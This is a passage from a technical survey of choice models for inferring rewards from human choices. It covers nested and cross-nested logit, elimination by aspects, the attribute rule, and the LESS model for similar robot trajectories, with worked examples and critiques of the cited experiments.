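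Researchers sometimes estimate values of λ above 1. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) cites an analysis of telephone use and another of product bundles, where a value above 1 is plausible because the items in a bundle complement each other. Some values above 1 remain consistent with random utility for particular rewards, but for any λ above 1, some rewards lead to choice probabilities that violate regularity. In reward learning, an estimate above 1 may mean that the options complement one another or that the researcher has grouped them wrongly.

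### How much of IIA remains

IIA still holds within a group. The odds between B and B' depend only on their own rewards and λ, so they stay the same when the train stops running. IIA fails between groups, since adding B' changes the odds of A against B. The lecture slides *Generalized Extreme Value Models* show that the ratio of the probabilities of two options in different groups depends on every option in those two groups but no others. If bicycles form a third group, a new bicycle path therefore reduces the probabilities of choosing trains and buses by the same proportion.

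Kovach and Tserenjigmid proved that these two properties, which textbooks often present as the definition of nested logit, describe a broader class of models in which a group's value need not be a log-sum. One model in that class gives each group the value of its most noticeable option. An expensive, eye-catching product can then draw people to a brand whose cheaper product they buy. The log-sum with λ at or below 1 rules this out. So a dataset can pass every test of IIA within groups and still not fit nested logit.

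Even in the broader class, at least one pair among any three options must keep the same odds when the third is added, because either two of the options share a group or all three are in different groups. The groups also cannot overlap, so if B is grouped with B' and B' with B″, then B is grouped with B″. This rules out a chain of options in which each resembles the next but the first and last have little in common.

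### Options that belong to several groups

A carpool resembles driving alone because both use a car, and it resembles a bus because both involve other passengers. Cross-nested logit lets the carpool belong to a group with each. Each option i has a weight αᵢₖ for each group k, and its weights sum to 1. The probability of choosing an option is the sum, over all groups, of the probability of choosing the group times the probability of choosing the option within that group.

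The model belongs to the generalized extreme value family, which McFadden defined in the same 1978 paper. Write y(i) = exp(r(i)) and choose a function G of all the y values. G must be nonnegative, and multiplying every y by some number must multiply G by the same number. G must also grow without limit as any y does. Its first derivatives cannot be negative, its mixed second derivatives cannot be positive, and the signs keep alternating for higher orders. Every such function gives a random utility model with the probabilities

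P(i) = y(i) · (∂G/∂y(i)) / G.

If G is the plain sum of the y values, the result is the Boltzmann model. Nested logit for the running example uses G = y(A) + (y(B)^(1/λ) + y(B')^(1/λ))^λ, and cross-nested logit uses

G = Σₖ ( Σᵢ (αᵢₖ·y(i))^(1/λ) )^λ.

The outer sum runs over groups and the inner one over options. If λ can differ between groups, the model is called generalized nested logit.

Suppose driving alone, carpooling and taking the bus all have a reward of 0, the carpool has a weight of one half in each group, and λ = 0.5. Each group then has a probability of 0.5. Within its group, driving alone is chosen over the carpool with probability 0.8, because the formula squares the carpool's weight. The final shares are 0.4 for driving alone, 0.2 for the carpool and 0.4 for the bus. The carpool has the smallest share because it competes with both of the other options.

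This flexibility complicates reward inference because a Boltzmann model can now infer a false reward gap even from pairwise choices. In ordinary nested logit, two options with equal rewards are always chosen equally often when nothing else is available. In the cross-nested example, people offered only driving alone and the carpool would choose driving alone 55 percent of the time, although the rewards are equal. A Boltzmann model fitted to these choices would infer a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.69 if it were fitted to choices among all three options.

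Kovach and Tserenjigmid found a more general problem. If the researcher can choose the groups, weights and λ freely, cross-nested logit can reproduce any set of choice probabilities exactly, including ones that violate regularity. Keeping λ at or below 1 restores regularity, but Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire had already proved that the restricted model can approximate any random utility model. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the groups are right, because the model rules out only what the researcher's restrictions exclude.

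### Where the groups come from

Most researchers set the groups by hand, and in transport or housing the groups are often obvious. Trajectories have no ready-made categories, but a robotics researcher could group them by the side on which they pass an obstacle. A λ below 1 would then reduce the effect of each group's volume. In the earlier example of a gap and an open space with ten times its volume, an indifferent person is predicted to use the gap one time in eleven. Treating the two kinds of route as groups raises this to 24 percent at λ = 0.5, and to nearly 50 percent as λ approaches 0.

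Many movements do not divide neatly into groups. Clustering them by their features would produce groups automatically, but two movements a millimeter apart could fall on opposite sides of a boundary and count as unrelated. Texts clustered by their embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts near one another, would have the same problem. Overlapping groups soften the boundaries. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (Smits, Pel and colleagues, 2018) compares route choice models including link-nested logit, in which each road segment defines a group and a route belongs to the groups of all its segments. Another transport model, nested recursive logit, avoids listing the routes by treating a trip as a series of choices at junctions.

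Nested logit is also harder to estimate when the choice set is large. McFadden used IIA to prove that, when the Boltzmann model is correct, a researcher can estimate its rewards from the chosen option and a random sample of the others. Nested logit requires the log-sum over the whole group, and a sample that contains 5 of a group's 500 members underestimates it unless the researcher corrects for the sampling.

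### Learning groups from choices

*On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) presents what seems to be the first algorithm for finding the groups automatically. The algorithm checks which options leave the odds between two others unchanged, and uses the results to build a tree of groups and subgroups. If it can look up exact choice probabilities for any choice set, its running time grows with the square of the number of options, and Benson and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on that rate. Real data give only noisy frequencies for a few choice sets, so they also wrote a version for sparse data.

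They applied it to clicks on types of Japanese restaurant in search results, to the music genres that last.fm listeners played next, and to transport choices. In the music data, the choice set was the last three genres the person had played. They also tested IIA directly by checking whether quantities that should have the same distribution under IIA actually did. In the 2017 slides *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, Tomkins summarizes recent results on whether IIA holds as "sometimes yes, sometimes no". In a later master's thesis, Ju compared the algorithm with a new one based on clustering. On real datasets, neither found a tree that improved on the Boltzmann model.

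Aboutaleb and colleagues object to looking for groups before specifying the rewards. Noise is whatever the reward function leaves out, so whether two options have correlated noise depends on which features the function includes. Two buses may have correlated noise only because the function lacks a feature for crowding, and adding that feature could remove the correlation. Aboutaleb and colleagues therefore estimate the tree, the λ values and the rewards together, using an optimization method that searches over trees. In simulations with eight options, the method recovered the correct tree in all 35 trials with 25,000 choices each, but it sometimes missed groups when trials had 10,000 choices.

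They then applied the method to 8,936 choices among six ways of travelling to work in Massachusetts. The search visited 45 of the more than 2,700 possible trees. The table compares the best tree with two groupings that a researcher might choose by intuition. Lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Grouping | Misfit on 2,234 held-out choices | Misfit on all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tree | 1,874 | 7,492 |
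| No groups (Boltzmann) | 1,883 | 7,511 |
| Walk and bike; car and carpools | 1,887 | 7,523 |
| Transit and carpools; walk, bike and car | 1,888 | 7,487 |

The numbers are negative log-likelihoods. Aboutaleb and colleagues call the learned tree's fit much superior, which seems too strong, because on held-out data the tree gave the observed choices a probability only about 0.4 percent higher, on average, than the Boltzmann model did. On the full dataset, one of the intuitive groupings fit better than the learned tree. The other fit worse than the Boltzmann model, which has no groups. Setting every λ to 1 would have matched that model exactly, so the optimizer had probably not found the best parameters. The clearest result is that both intuitive groupings did worse than no groups on held-out choices. The learned tree grouped walking with cycling, with a λ of about 0.23, but did not group cars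 with carpools.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid offer a method that takes less computation and does not require fitting the full model. It measures how much the log odds between each pair of options vary across choice sets, and puts two options in the same group if their odds stay nearly constant. Varying the threshold for "nearly constant" yields no more candidate groupings than there are options, and a second measure, which also checks the odds between groups, selects the best. In simulations with six options in two groups, the method found the correct groups in every trial with small errors and in more than 97 percent of trials with larger ones. Some later models do not use groups. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, by Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, extends the Boltzmann model so that it can learn certain effects of the choice set directly.

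The methods that compare odds across choice sets need the same options to appear repeatedly. Restaurant types and music genres do, but a demonstrated trajectory or a language model's answer may appear only once. Learning groups for such one-time options would require a rule that assigns new options to groups by their features. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) argues that even where an algorithm can learn the groups, the researcher's subject knowledge remains important.

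### Use in reward learning for AI

In the studies described here, nested logit produced small or inconsistent gains in modeling the choices of commuters, diners and music listeners. It has been proposed for AI systems but little tested there. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) proposes a general method for training language models on choices from lists of answers, and includes nested logit among the random utility models that could supply the probabilities. Its experiments with three language models use the Boltzmann model and a model based on rankings. Both improved on training methods that use only pairs, but neither groups similar answers, so the results cannot show whether nested logit would infer a better reward. Testing that would require group labels for the answers in each list and a way to estimate λ, whose value can change which answer the fitted reward ranks first.

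## Choosing by shared features: elimination by aspects and the attribute rule

Nested logit requires someone to sort the options into groups first. Elimination by aspects, a model that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972, instead requires a list of each option's features, which Tversky called aspects. The more two options' lists overlap, the more similar the options are. An aspect can be a quality, such as being a bus, or a threshold, such as costing less than $20. In both cases, an option either has the aspect or lacks it. The lists can overlap in any way, so a carpool can share one aspect with driving alone and another with the bus.

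### How the elimination works

Each aspect k has a positive weight wₖ, which measures how much the person cares about it. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) describes the choice as a repeated step. The person considers the aspects that some of the remaining options have and others lack, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and drops every option without it. They repeat this until one option remains, and choose that one. Someone buying a house might first drop everything over budget and then everything without a garden. On another day, the same person might start with the garden and end up with a different house.

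The probability of choosing option x from choice set C depends on the probabilities for smaller sets:

P(x | C) = Σ (wₖ / W) · P(x | Cₖ), where the sum runs over the aspects of x that at least one other option in C lacks.

W is the total weight of all aspects that some but not all options in C have, and Cₖ is the set of options in C that have aspect k. If every option has only one aspect and shares it with no other option, the first draw determines the choice, and the probability of x is the weight w of its aspect divided by the sum of all the weights. This is the Boltzmann model with a reward of ln w, so the logarithm of an option's total weight is the natural counterpart of its reward.

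The first draw also settles any choice between two options:

P(x over y) = U(x − y) / ( U(x − y) + U(y − x) ),

where U(x − y) is the total weight of the aspects that x has and y lacks. Shared aspects cancel, however heavy they are. If two apartments are both close to work, that closeness has no effect on the choice between them, even if the person cares about it more than anything else. Frank Restle had proposed this pairwise formula in 1961, and a little algebra turns it into

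P(x over y) = 1/2 + ( U(x) − U(y) ) / 2D,

where U(x) is the total weight of x and D is the total weight of the aspects that only one of the two options has. In pairs, then, the model belongs to the class that He and Natenzon studied, in which the choice depends on a gap in value divided by a distance. It satisfies moderate transitivity, and with suitable weights it reproduces all three results of the rectangle experiment.

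### The A, B, B' example with aspect weights

Let A have one aspect, of weight 1. Let B and B' share an aspect of weight s, and give each of them a private aspect of weight 1 − s. All three options then have a total weight of 1, and people choose evenly between any two. When all three are available, the total weight is 3 − s, and A wins only if the first draw falls on its own aspect, so

P(A) = 1 / (3 − s).

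| Shared weight s | P(A) | P(B) and P(B'), each | False advantage of A in a Boltzmann fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 1 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

In effect, B and B' together count as 2 − s options. Small differences add up when there are many near-duplicates. With ten near-duplicates and s = 0.9, the private aspects together weigh as much as one whole option, and A's probability is 0.34, compared with 0.50 if the ten were perfect duplicates and 0.09 under the Boltzmann model.

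Kohli and Jedidi work through Debreu's original version of the problem, with two recordings of a Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. Suppose the Beethoven aspect has a weight of 1.2, the Debussy aspect has a weight of 1, and the differences between the two Beethoven recordings have almost no weight. Offered one recording of each composer, the person picks Beethoven 55 percent of the time. With both Beethoven recordings available, the person picks Debussy 45 percent of the time and each Beethoven recording 27 percent. Adding the second Beethoven recording therefore makes Debussy more popular than the first, which reverses their original order. No model that satisfies order independence can produce this reversal, because order independence means that the order of two options' probabilities never depends on the rest of the choice set.

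### Unequal rewards

Now let A have one aspect of weight 3. B and B' share an aspect of weight 3, B has a private aspect of weight 1, and B' has one of weight 0.5. The totals are 3 for A, 4 for B and 3.5 for B', so B is the best option and A the worst.

When all three options are available, A's probability is 3/7.5, or 0.40. B is chosen if the first draw falls on its private aspect, with probability 1/7.5, or if the draw falls on the shared aspect, with probability 3/7.5, and B then beats B', with probability 2/3. B's total probability is therefore 1/7.5 + (3/7.5)(2/3) = 0.40, which leaves 0.20 for B'. The table compares the true differences in log weight with those inferred under a Boltzmann model.

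| Difference in reward | True | Fit to that pair alone | Fit to choices among all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| B' − A | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| B − B' | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The fit to the full choice set ties A with B and puts B' far below A, although B' is better than A. Comparisons that include A give the right answer, because A shares nothing with the other options. But the comparison between B and B' exaggerates their difference fivefold, because the heavy aspect they share cancels. A single Boltzmann model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons places B 0.47 above A and B' 0.02 below A. So pairwise data, which were harmless when the rewards were equal, can also reverse a ranking.

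Nested logit would behave almost identically to elimination by aspects. With λ = 0.19, it reproduces the choices in all three pairs exactly and predicts 0.41 for A in the full set, compared with 0.40 under elimination by aspects. Detecting that difference would take thousands of choices. In *On the Equivalence between Elimination-by-Aspects and Generalised Extreme Value Models*, Batley and Daly (2006) found a one-to-one mapping between the parameters of the two models for a special case with three options and two aspects.

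### Experiments on the similarity effect

The similarity effect is the tendency of a new option to take most of its share from the options it resembles. Tversky looked for it in three tasks. People judged which pattern contained the most dots, chose among college applicants with different scores for intelligence and motivation, and chose among gambles with different prizes and chances of winning. In each set of three options, two resembled each other and the third did not. Under Luce's rule, choices from pairs should predict choices from all three. This prediction held for the dots, but people chose the dissimilar applicant or gamble from the full set more often than Luce's rule predicts.

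The difference may arise partly because people judge dots only by their number, while applicants and gambles have separate good points that compete for attention. This cannot be the whole explanation, because similarity did affect judgments of rectangles, which also concerned a single quantity.

Other experiments had already cast doubt on Luce's rule. Kohli and Jedidi list five publications from 1958 to 1969 that reported violations of order independence. In one of them, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak (1963) tested choices among gambles, some of which were very similar.

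Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno (1971) showed participants pairs of celebrities and asked which of the two they would rather talk with for an hour. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, so some pairs were much more alike than others. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, report that the answers violated strong stochastic transitivity in 46 percent of the possible triplets of celebrities, compared with 25 percent of triplets in an earlier experiment with gambles. This condition requires that if people choose x over y and y over z at least half the time each, they choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two proportions. The Boltzmann model and Thurstone's Case V both imply it. Some of these violations must be due to chance, because small samples easily reverse the order of two nearly equal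 proportions, but Rumelhart and Greeno also found that Restle's formula fit their data better than Luce's.

Elimination by aspects also has trouble with some results of this kind. Rieskamp and colleagues describe three gambles with nearly the same expected value: a 29 percent chance of $3, a 5 percent chance of $17.50 and a 9 percent chance of $9.70. People preferred the $3 gamble to the $17.50 one 59 percent of the time, and the $17.50 gamble to the $9.70 one 72 percent of the time. They preferred the $3 gamble to the $9.70 one only 51 percent of the time. The $17.50 and $9.70 gambles have similar probabilities, which makes the difference in their prizes stand out, as elimination by aspects would suggest. But the model requires the last figure to be at least 59 percent. Rieskamp and colleagues derived the percentages from ratings of how strongly people preferred each gamble, so the result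 is weaker evidence against the model than direct choices would be.

### Preference trees

In its general form, elimination by aspects has far too many parameters. Ten options allow 1,022 possible aspects, one for every group of options short of the full set, but comparing all the pairs yields only 45 probabilities. In 1979, Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed a restricted version in which the aspects form a tree. For any two aspects, either the sets of options that have them don't overlap or one set contains the other. Each branch represents the aspects that all the options beyond it share, and its length is the total weight of those aspects. A tree for ten options has at most 18 branches.

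The tree also simplifies the calculation. At each fork, the person takes a branch with probability proportional to its own length plus the lengths of all the branches beyond it. In the unequal example, the branch leading to B and B' has a length of 3, and the two private branches beyond it have lengths of 1 and 0.5, so the person takes it with probability 4.5/7.5. At the next fork, the person chooses B with probability 2/3, so B's overall probability is 0.40, as before. Tversky and Sattath proved that this procedure, which they called hierarchical elimination, gives the same probabilities as elimination by aspects on the same tree.

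For Rumelhart and Greeno's celebrities, a natural tree has one branch per profession, with three people on each. A tree cannot represent a politician who used to be a film star, because that person would share aspects with people on two branches. Such overlap requires the general model, just as overlapping groups of options required cross-nested logit.

Marketing researchers developed the idea further. Hauser's *Agendas and Consumer Choice* generalized hierarchical elimination to study agendas, which constrain the order in which people narrow down their options. Lehmann and Moore's *A Combined Simply Scalable and Tree-Based Preference Model* (1991) introduced a model that includes both a strict tree and Luce's rule as special cases. The model predicted soft-drink preferences significantly better than Luce's rule did, though only in a small illustration.

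### What counts as the reward

A researcher who wants to infer a reward from such choices must decide which quantity to treat as the reward, and the obvious candidate is an option's total weight. By the pairwise formula, people choose the option with the larger total more than half the time, so ranking options by total weight matches the majority choice in every pair. If total weight is the reward, elimination looks like a shortcut that people use because weighing everything up is laborious, and any choice of an option with a smaller total is an error. The researcher can then have a robot maximize total weight.

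The person never adds up an option's strengths, so once an aspect has eliminated an option, no strength elsewhere can bring it back. Suppose one apartment is in a safe area, an aspect of weight 1, and another is not but has k conveniences that the first lacks, each also of weight 1. The person chooses the second apartment with odds of k to 1. In a Boltzmann model whose reward is a weighted sum of features, each convenience multiplies the odds by the same factor. A researcher who observed odds of 1 to 1 with one convenience and 2 to 1 with two would infer that each convenience doubles the odds, and would predict 512 to 1 with ten. The actual odds would be 10 to 1, so the additive model badly underestimates how often the person chooses the safe apartment.

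In Kohli and Jedidi's account, a person's ranking of the aspects varies from one choice to the next. They add an independent Gumbel draw to the logarithm of each aspect's weight and rank the aspects by the totals. The person uses this ranking for the whole decision, checking the highest-ranked aspect first and moving down the list until one option remains. Kohli and Jedidi proved that this yields exactly the probabilities of elimination by aspects. So Luce's rule, and IIA with it, holds for the aspects even though it fails for the options. Tversky similarly thought that a person in a given state of mind makes a fully determined choice and that the probabilities reflect changes in state of mind.

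If that account is right, the person has a set of priority orders, each of which applies some of the time, rather than a single reward function. A robot that maximizes total weight always picks the apartment with ten conveniences over the safe one. This is always correct if total weight is the reward, and the person makes a mistake one time in eleven by choosing the safe apartment. But if the person wants what the priority order selects, the robot is wrong one time in eleven, when safety comes first and no number of conveniences would make up for its absence.

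More choices of the same kind cannot settle the question, because both interpretations predict the same choice probabilities. Other evidence might, such as whether people who chose the safe apartment change their minds when they see all the conveniences listed. The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) took the influence of similarity on decisions as a clue to how people compare options, and a researcher would have to understand that process before calling some choices errors.

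### The attribute rule

The attribute rule, which Gul and colleagues introduced in 2014, stops after two steps. The person picks an attribute by Luce's rule from all those that at least one available option has, and then picks an option with that attribute by a second use of Luce's rule:

P(x | C) = Σ (wₖ / W) · ( ηₖ(x) / Σ ηₖ(y) ), where the outer sum runs over the attributes of x and the inner sum over every option y in C.

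The value wₖ measures how desirable attribute k is, and W is the total value of all attributes present in C. The intensity ηₖ(x) is a whole number that measures how strongly option x has attribute k, and it is zero if x lacks the attribute. If no two options share an attribute, the rule reduces to Luce's.

The attribute rule can handle exact duplicates. Gul and colleagues reproduce every share in their example of a train and three buses by setting the value of the bus attribute to 3, the value of the train attribute to 2 and every intensity to 1. In the A, B, B' example, if A has one attribute and B and B' share another of equal value, the shares are exactly 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Elimination by aspects can only approach these shares, because no aspect separates two identical options and the process never ends once only B and B' remain.

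A set of options can also duplicate a single option. In another example from Gul and colleagues, airline r flies to two destinations, airline s only to the first and airline t only to the second. The traveler likes both destinations equally and does not care about airlines. Offered r and s, the traveler picks the second destination half the time, which requires flying with r. The other half, the traveler picks the first destination and chooses either airline at random. The probability of r is therefore 3/4, and the same holds for r against t. With all three airlines available, it is 1/2. Luce's rule would predict 3/5 from the pairwise probabilities. Elimination by aspects does only a little better, since any version that matches those probabilities gives r at least 0.56.

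Elimination by aspects ignores a feature that all the remaining options have, whereas under the attribute rule, people may still pick that feature and then choose among the options more or less at random. In the unequal example, with every intensity equal to 0 or 1, people choose B over B' 56 percent of the time under the attribute rule and 67 percent of the time under elimination by aspects. With intensities restricted this way, the attribute rule cannot reproduce the rectangle experiment, because overlap does not sharpen comparisons enough.

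Intensities above 1 remove that limit and allow cyclic preferences. Gul and colleagues construct three options in which people choose r over s, s over t and t over r, each with probability 0.6. Each option beats the next because it has more of the attribute they share. A Boltzmann model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would give all three options the same reward and predict a probability of 0.5 for every choice.

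Gul and colleagues proved that every attribute rule is a random utility model and that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. Attribute rules therefore obey regularity, which means that adding an option cannot raise the share of an existing one. They cannot produce the attraction effect that Trueblood (2013) studied in *Not Just for Consumers* if an inferior decoy raises the share of the option it resembles above that option's share without the decoy. Elimination by aspects is also a random utility model, so attribute rules can approximate every version of it, but the airline example shows that elimination by aspects cannot approximate every attribute rule.

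With that much freedom, it matters whether the attributes can be inferred from choices. Gul and colleagues emphasize that attributes depend on the chooser, so two buses of different colors are duplicates only for someone who does not care about color. They define two sets of options as duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probabilities of the remaining options. They proved that if the collection of options is very rich, choices determine the attributes, their relative values and, apart from a scale factor for each attribute, their intensities. A collection is rich enough if, for example, every attribute has an option with no other attribute, and each such option has many duplicates. In smaller collections, several sets of attributes can explain the same choices, and they may assign different values to an unseen option.

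Gul and colleagues also extend the rule to sequences of decisions, where different paths to the same outcome can create duplicates even if the final outcomes have nothing in common. The rule treats a decision that leads to several outcomes as a bundle of those outcomes, so postponing part of a choice does not change the probability of outcomes outside the bundle. But removing a chance to choose an outcome can make that outcome more likely. Suppose a person likes s and t equally and can take either one at each of three stages, or wait at either of the first two. The probability of ending with s is one half. Removing s from the last stage raises it to 0.54, because the person becomes more likely to take s while it is still available. A researcher who applied the Boltzmann model to the final outcomes would infer a slight preference for s.

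### Use in reward learning

Reward learning has made almost no direct use of either model. The clearest influence is on LESS, Bobu and colleagues' trajectory model, which softens the attribute rule. Elimination by aspects has been little used in practice in any field. Kohli and Jedidi attribute this partly to the lack of a theory of its errors and partly to its distance from the usual assumption that people maximize utility. Their derivation addresses both problems and implies that researchers can estimate the weights by modifying existing maximum likelihood methods for logit models. They also cite Görür and colleagues (2006), who estimated elimination by aspects from pairwise comparisons, the most common format for feedback on language models.

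The aspects are harder to obtain. A robot's distance from a table edge varies continuously, so a researcher would have to choose thresholds to turn it into aspects, such as staying at least 10 centimeters away. Like the boundaries between groups of trajectories, these thresholds would separate some movements that are almost identical.

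## Discounting similar trajectories in robotics with the LESS model

LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections) measures the similarity of every pair of trajectories on a continuous scale, which avoids sharp boundaries between movements. Bobu and colleagues meant it to replace the Boltzmann model both for predicting what people will do and for inferring what they want.

### From the attribute rule to LESS

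LESS describes each trajectory ξ by a feature vector φ(ξ), a list of the numbers on which the reward depends, such as the arm's height above a table and its distance from a laptop. The derivation starts from the attribute rule, in which a person picks an attribute and then an option that has it. Bobu and colleagues treat a trajectory's whole feature vector as one attribute, whose value is the exponential of its reward. If several trajectories have the same vector, the person picks one of them at random. The probability of a trajectory is then

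P(ξ) = ( exp(r(ξ)) / Σ exp(r(φ)) ) · 1/n(ξ),

where the sum runs over the distinct feature vectors and n(ξ) is the number of available trajectories that have the same vector as ξ.

Exact matches are rare in a continuous space, so LESS replaces the count n(ξ) with a sum of similarities:

D(ξ) = Σ s(ξ, ξ′), summing over every trajectory ξ′ in the choice set, including ξ itself.

The similarity s is highest for trajectories with identical features and falls toward zero as the features move apart. D(ξ) is the feature density around ξ, and the model makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to its exponentiated reward divided by this density:

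P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / D(ξ).

When the choice set is a continuum, the sum in D(ξ) becomes an integral.

Suppose s is 1 for identical features. If no two trajectories have similar features, every density is 1 and LESS becomes the Boltzmann model. If the choice set contains groups of exact duplicates, each trajectory in a group of n has a density of n, and the group gets the same total probability as a single trajectory with that reward. Bobu and colleagues give an example with one path to the left of an obstacle and three near-identical paths to the right. LESS therefore gives the left path a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/4, and each right path 1/6.

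In the A, B, B' example, if B and B' have similarity s and A has no similarity to either, the densities are 1 for A and 1 + s for each of B and B'. Then P(A) = (1 + s)/(3 + s), which rises from 1/3 at s = 0 to 1/2 at s = 1.

| Similarity s of B and B' | P(A) | P(B) and P(B'), each | False advantage of A in a Boltzmann fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
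| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The false advantage equals ln(1 + s), the logarithm of the ratio between the densities. LESS is therefore a Boltzmann model that subtracts ln D(ξ) from each trajectory's reward. The researcher calculates this correction from the features before seeing any choices, so LESS needs no extra data to estimate it. Nested logit has to learn λ, and the probit has to learn the correlations, unless the researcher sets those by hand too.

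With only two options, the discount has no effect. Similarity is symmetric, so both trajectories have the same density, and the odds between them depend only on their rewards, as in the Boltzmann model. LESS therefore cannot reproduce the result of the rectangle experiment, in which people told similar rectangles apart more reliably than dissimilar ones. Nested logit, the probit and elimination by aspects all predict more reliable choices between similar options, whereas LESS corrects only for the number of similar options.

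### Measuring similarity

Bobu and colleagues measure similarity with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function of the distance between two feature vectors:

s(ξ, ξ′) ∝ exp( −‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ² ).

The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. Two trajectories one σ apart have 61 percent of the maximum similarity, and two that are three σ apart have about 1 percent. The discount matters only at intermediate bandwidths. If σ is very small, each trajectory is similar only to itself, and if σ is very large, all trajectories are equally similar to one another. In both cases every trajectory has the same density, so LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model.

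Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically with a method from density estimation. They scale the kernel so that its total area is 1, calculate the density around every available trajectory, and pick the σ that maximizes the sum of the log densities. As printed, the rule has no useful solution. Each trajectory counts as its own neighbor, and the scaled kernel's height at zero distance grows without limit as σ shrinks. The sum therefore also grows without limit as σ approaches zero, where LESS becomes the Boltzmann model. Statisticians usually avoid this by leaving each point out of its own density when choosing σ.

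Even with that repair, the automatically chosen σ may not match a person's sense of similarity. Suppose A, B and B' have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 1.1. The repaired rule gives σ ≈ 0.76. B and B' then have a similarity of 0.99, as they should, but A also has a similarity of 0.42 with B and 0.35 with B'. LESS therefore gives A a probability of 0.40, but a person who treats B and B' as one option would choose A half the time. The rule picks the width that best describes the spread of the trajectories, which may not reflect the differences people notice.

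The predictions of LESS also depend on the units of the features. In the Boltzmann model with a weighted sum of features, measuring a length in centimeters instead of meters doesn't change the predictions, because the weight on that feature can shrink by the same factor. Under LESS, the same change multiplies the differences between trajectories along that feature by 100. Unless the researcher rescales the features first, the feature with the largest numbers will dominate the similarity.

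*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a helpful way to see what LESS assumes. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares two methods of inferring rewards from demonstrations and proves that they are the same model with different reference distributions. Both have the form

P(ξ) ∝ q(ξ) · exp(r(ξ)),

where the reference distribution q(ξ) describes the behavior of someone to whom every trajectory is worth the same. One method takes q from the way the world responds to actions. The other also includes a baseline policy, meaning a default way of choosing actions. LESS fits the same form with q(ξ) proportional to 1/D(ξ). A person without preferences would spread choices evenly over trajectories under the Boltzmann model, and roughly evenly over the attainable feature values under LESS.

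LESS therefore doesn't depend on how an engineer parametrizes or samples the movements, but it does depend on how the engineer writes the features. Suppose a robot arm can pass a laptop at any distance up to one meter. With a narrow kernel, many trajectories and distance as the feature, LESS predicts that an indifferent person will stay more than half a meter away half the time. If the feature is the square of the distance, LESS predicts three quarters of the time. In the earlier example of a gap and an open space with ten times its volume, LESS gives the gap a probability of one half only if the routes through the open space all have about the same features. If the robot also has a feature for distance from a wall, for example, and the routes differ in that distance, they count as more than one option.

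### Do people choose this way?

Bobu and colleagues tested the basic prediction by asking people to choose a path past an obstacle. They recruited 80 people and excluded three. The control group had one path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 percent chose the left. The 37 people in the test group had the same two paths plus two more on the right that were similar to the existing right-hand path, and 41 percent chose the left.

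In the control condition, the left path's share was 47.5 percent, a slight preference for the right that both models' predictions must take into account. The Boltzmann model counts all three right-hand paths in full, so it predicts that the left path's share will fall to 0.475/(0.475 + 3 · 0.525), or 23 percent. LESS treats the right-hand paths as duplicates, so it predicts that the share will stay at 47.5 percent. The observed share was 41 percent, much closer to the LESS prediction.

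The experiment favors LESS, but more weakly than the gap between the two models' predictions suggests. The percentages correspond to 19 of 40 people in the control condition and 15 of 37 in the test condition. If the true control share were exactly 47.5 percent, as the published statistical test assumes, the choices in the test condition would be about 11 times as probable under LESS as under the Boltzmann model. But 40 people give only a rough estimate of that share, and estimating it jointly from both conditions reduces the ratio to about 4.

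A model with partial similarity would also predict the intermediate result. In nested logit, three equally good paths in one group are worth λ·ln 3 more than a single path, where λ is the dissimilarity parameter. The odds of going right rose from 1.11 to 1.44, a factor of 1.30, and setting 3^λ equal to 1.30 gives a λ of about 0.24. The 95 percent margin of error is about ±0.8, so the interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1. LESS could also match the shares if the similarity between the right-hand paths were about 0.65 instead of 1. Because the study had a single test condition and such clear-cut similarity, it cannot show whether the kernel measures the degree of similarity correctly. Any model that gives three near-duplicates little more probability than one would have done about as well.

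### Simulations with a known reward

The true reward is unknown in experiments with people, so Bobu and colleagues used simulated choices to test how the choice model affects the accuracy of inference. For each of eight candidate reward functions, they generated sets of demonstrations from the Boltzmann model and from LESS with 150 random seeds per model, which made 1,200 sets from each. They then ran Bayesian inference on every set with each model and recorded the posterior probability of the true reward.

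Inference was significantly better when it used the model that had generated the choices, whether that was LESS or the Boltzmann model. This is expected, because if each candidate reward is equally likely to be the true one, Bayesian inference with the correct choice model gives the true reward the highest expected log probability that any model can achieve. The simulation therefore cannot show which model describes people, but it does show that using the wrong one noticeably reduces accuracy. A researcher who applies LESS to people who actually treat every trajectory separately will lose accuracy in a similar way.

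### Learning too little in dense regions and too much in sparse ones

Bobu and colleagues trace the Boltzmann model's errors to its learning too little from demonstrations in dense regions of feature space and too much from those in sparse regions, with LESS as the standard for both.

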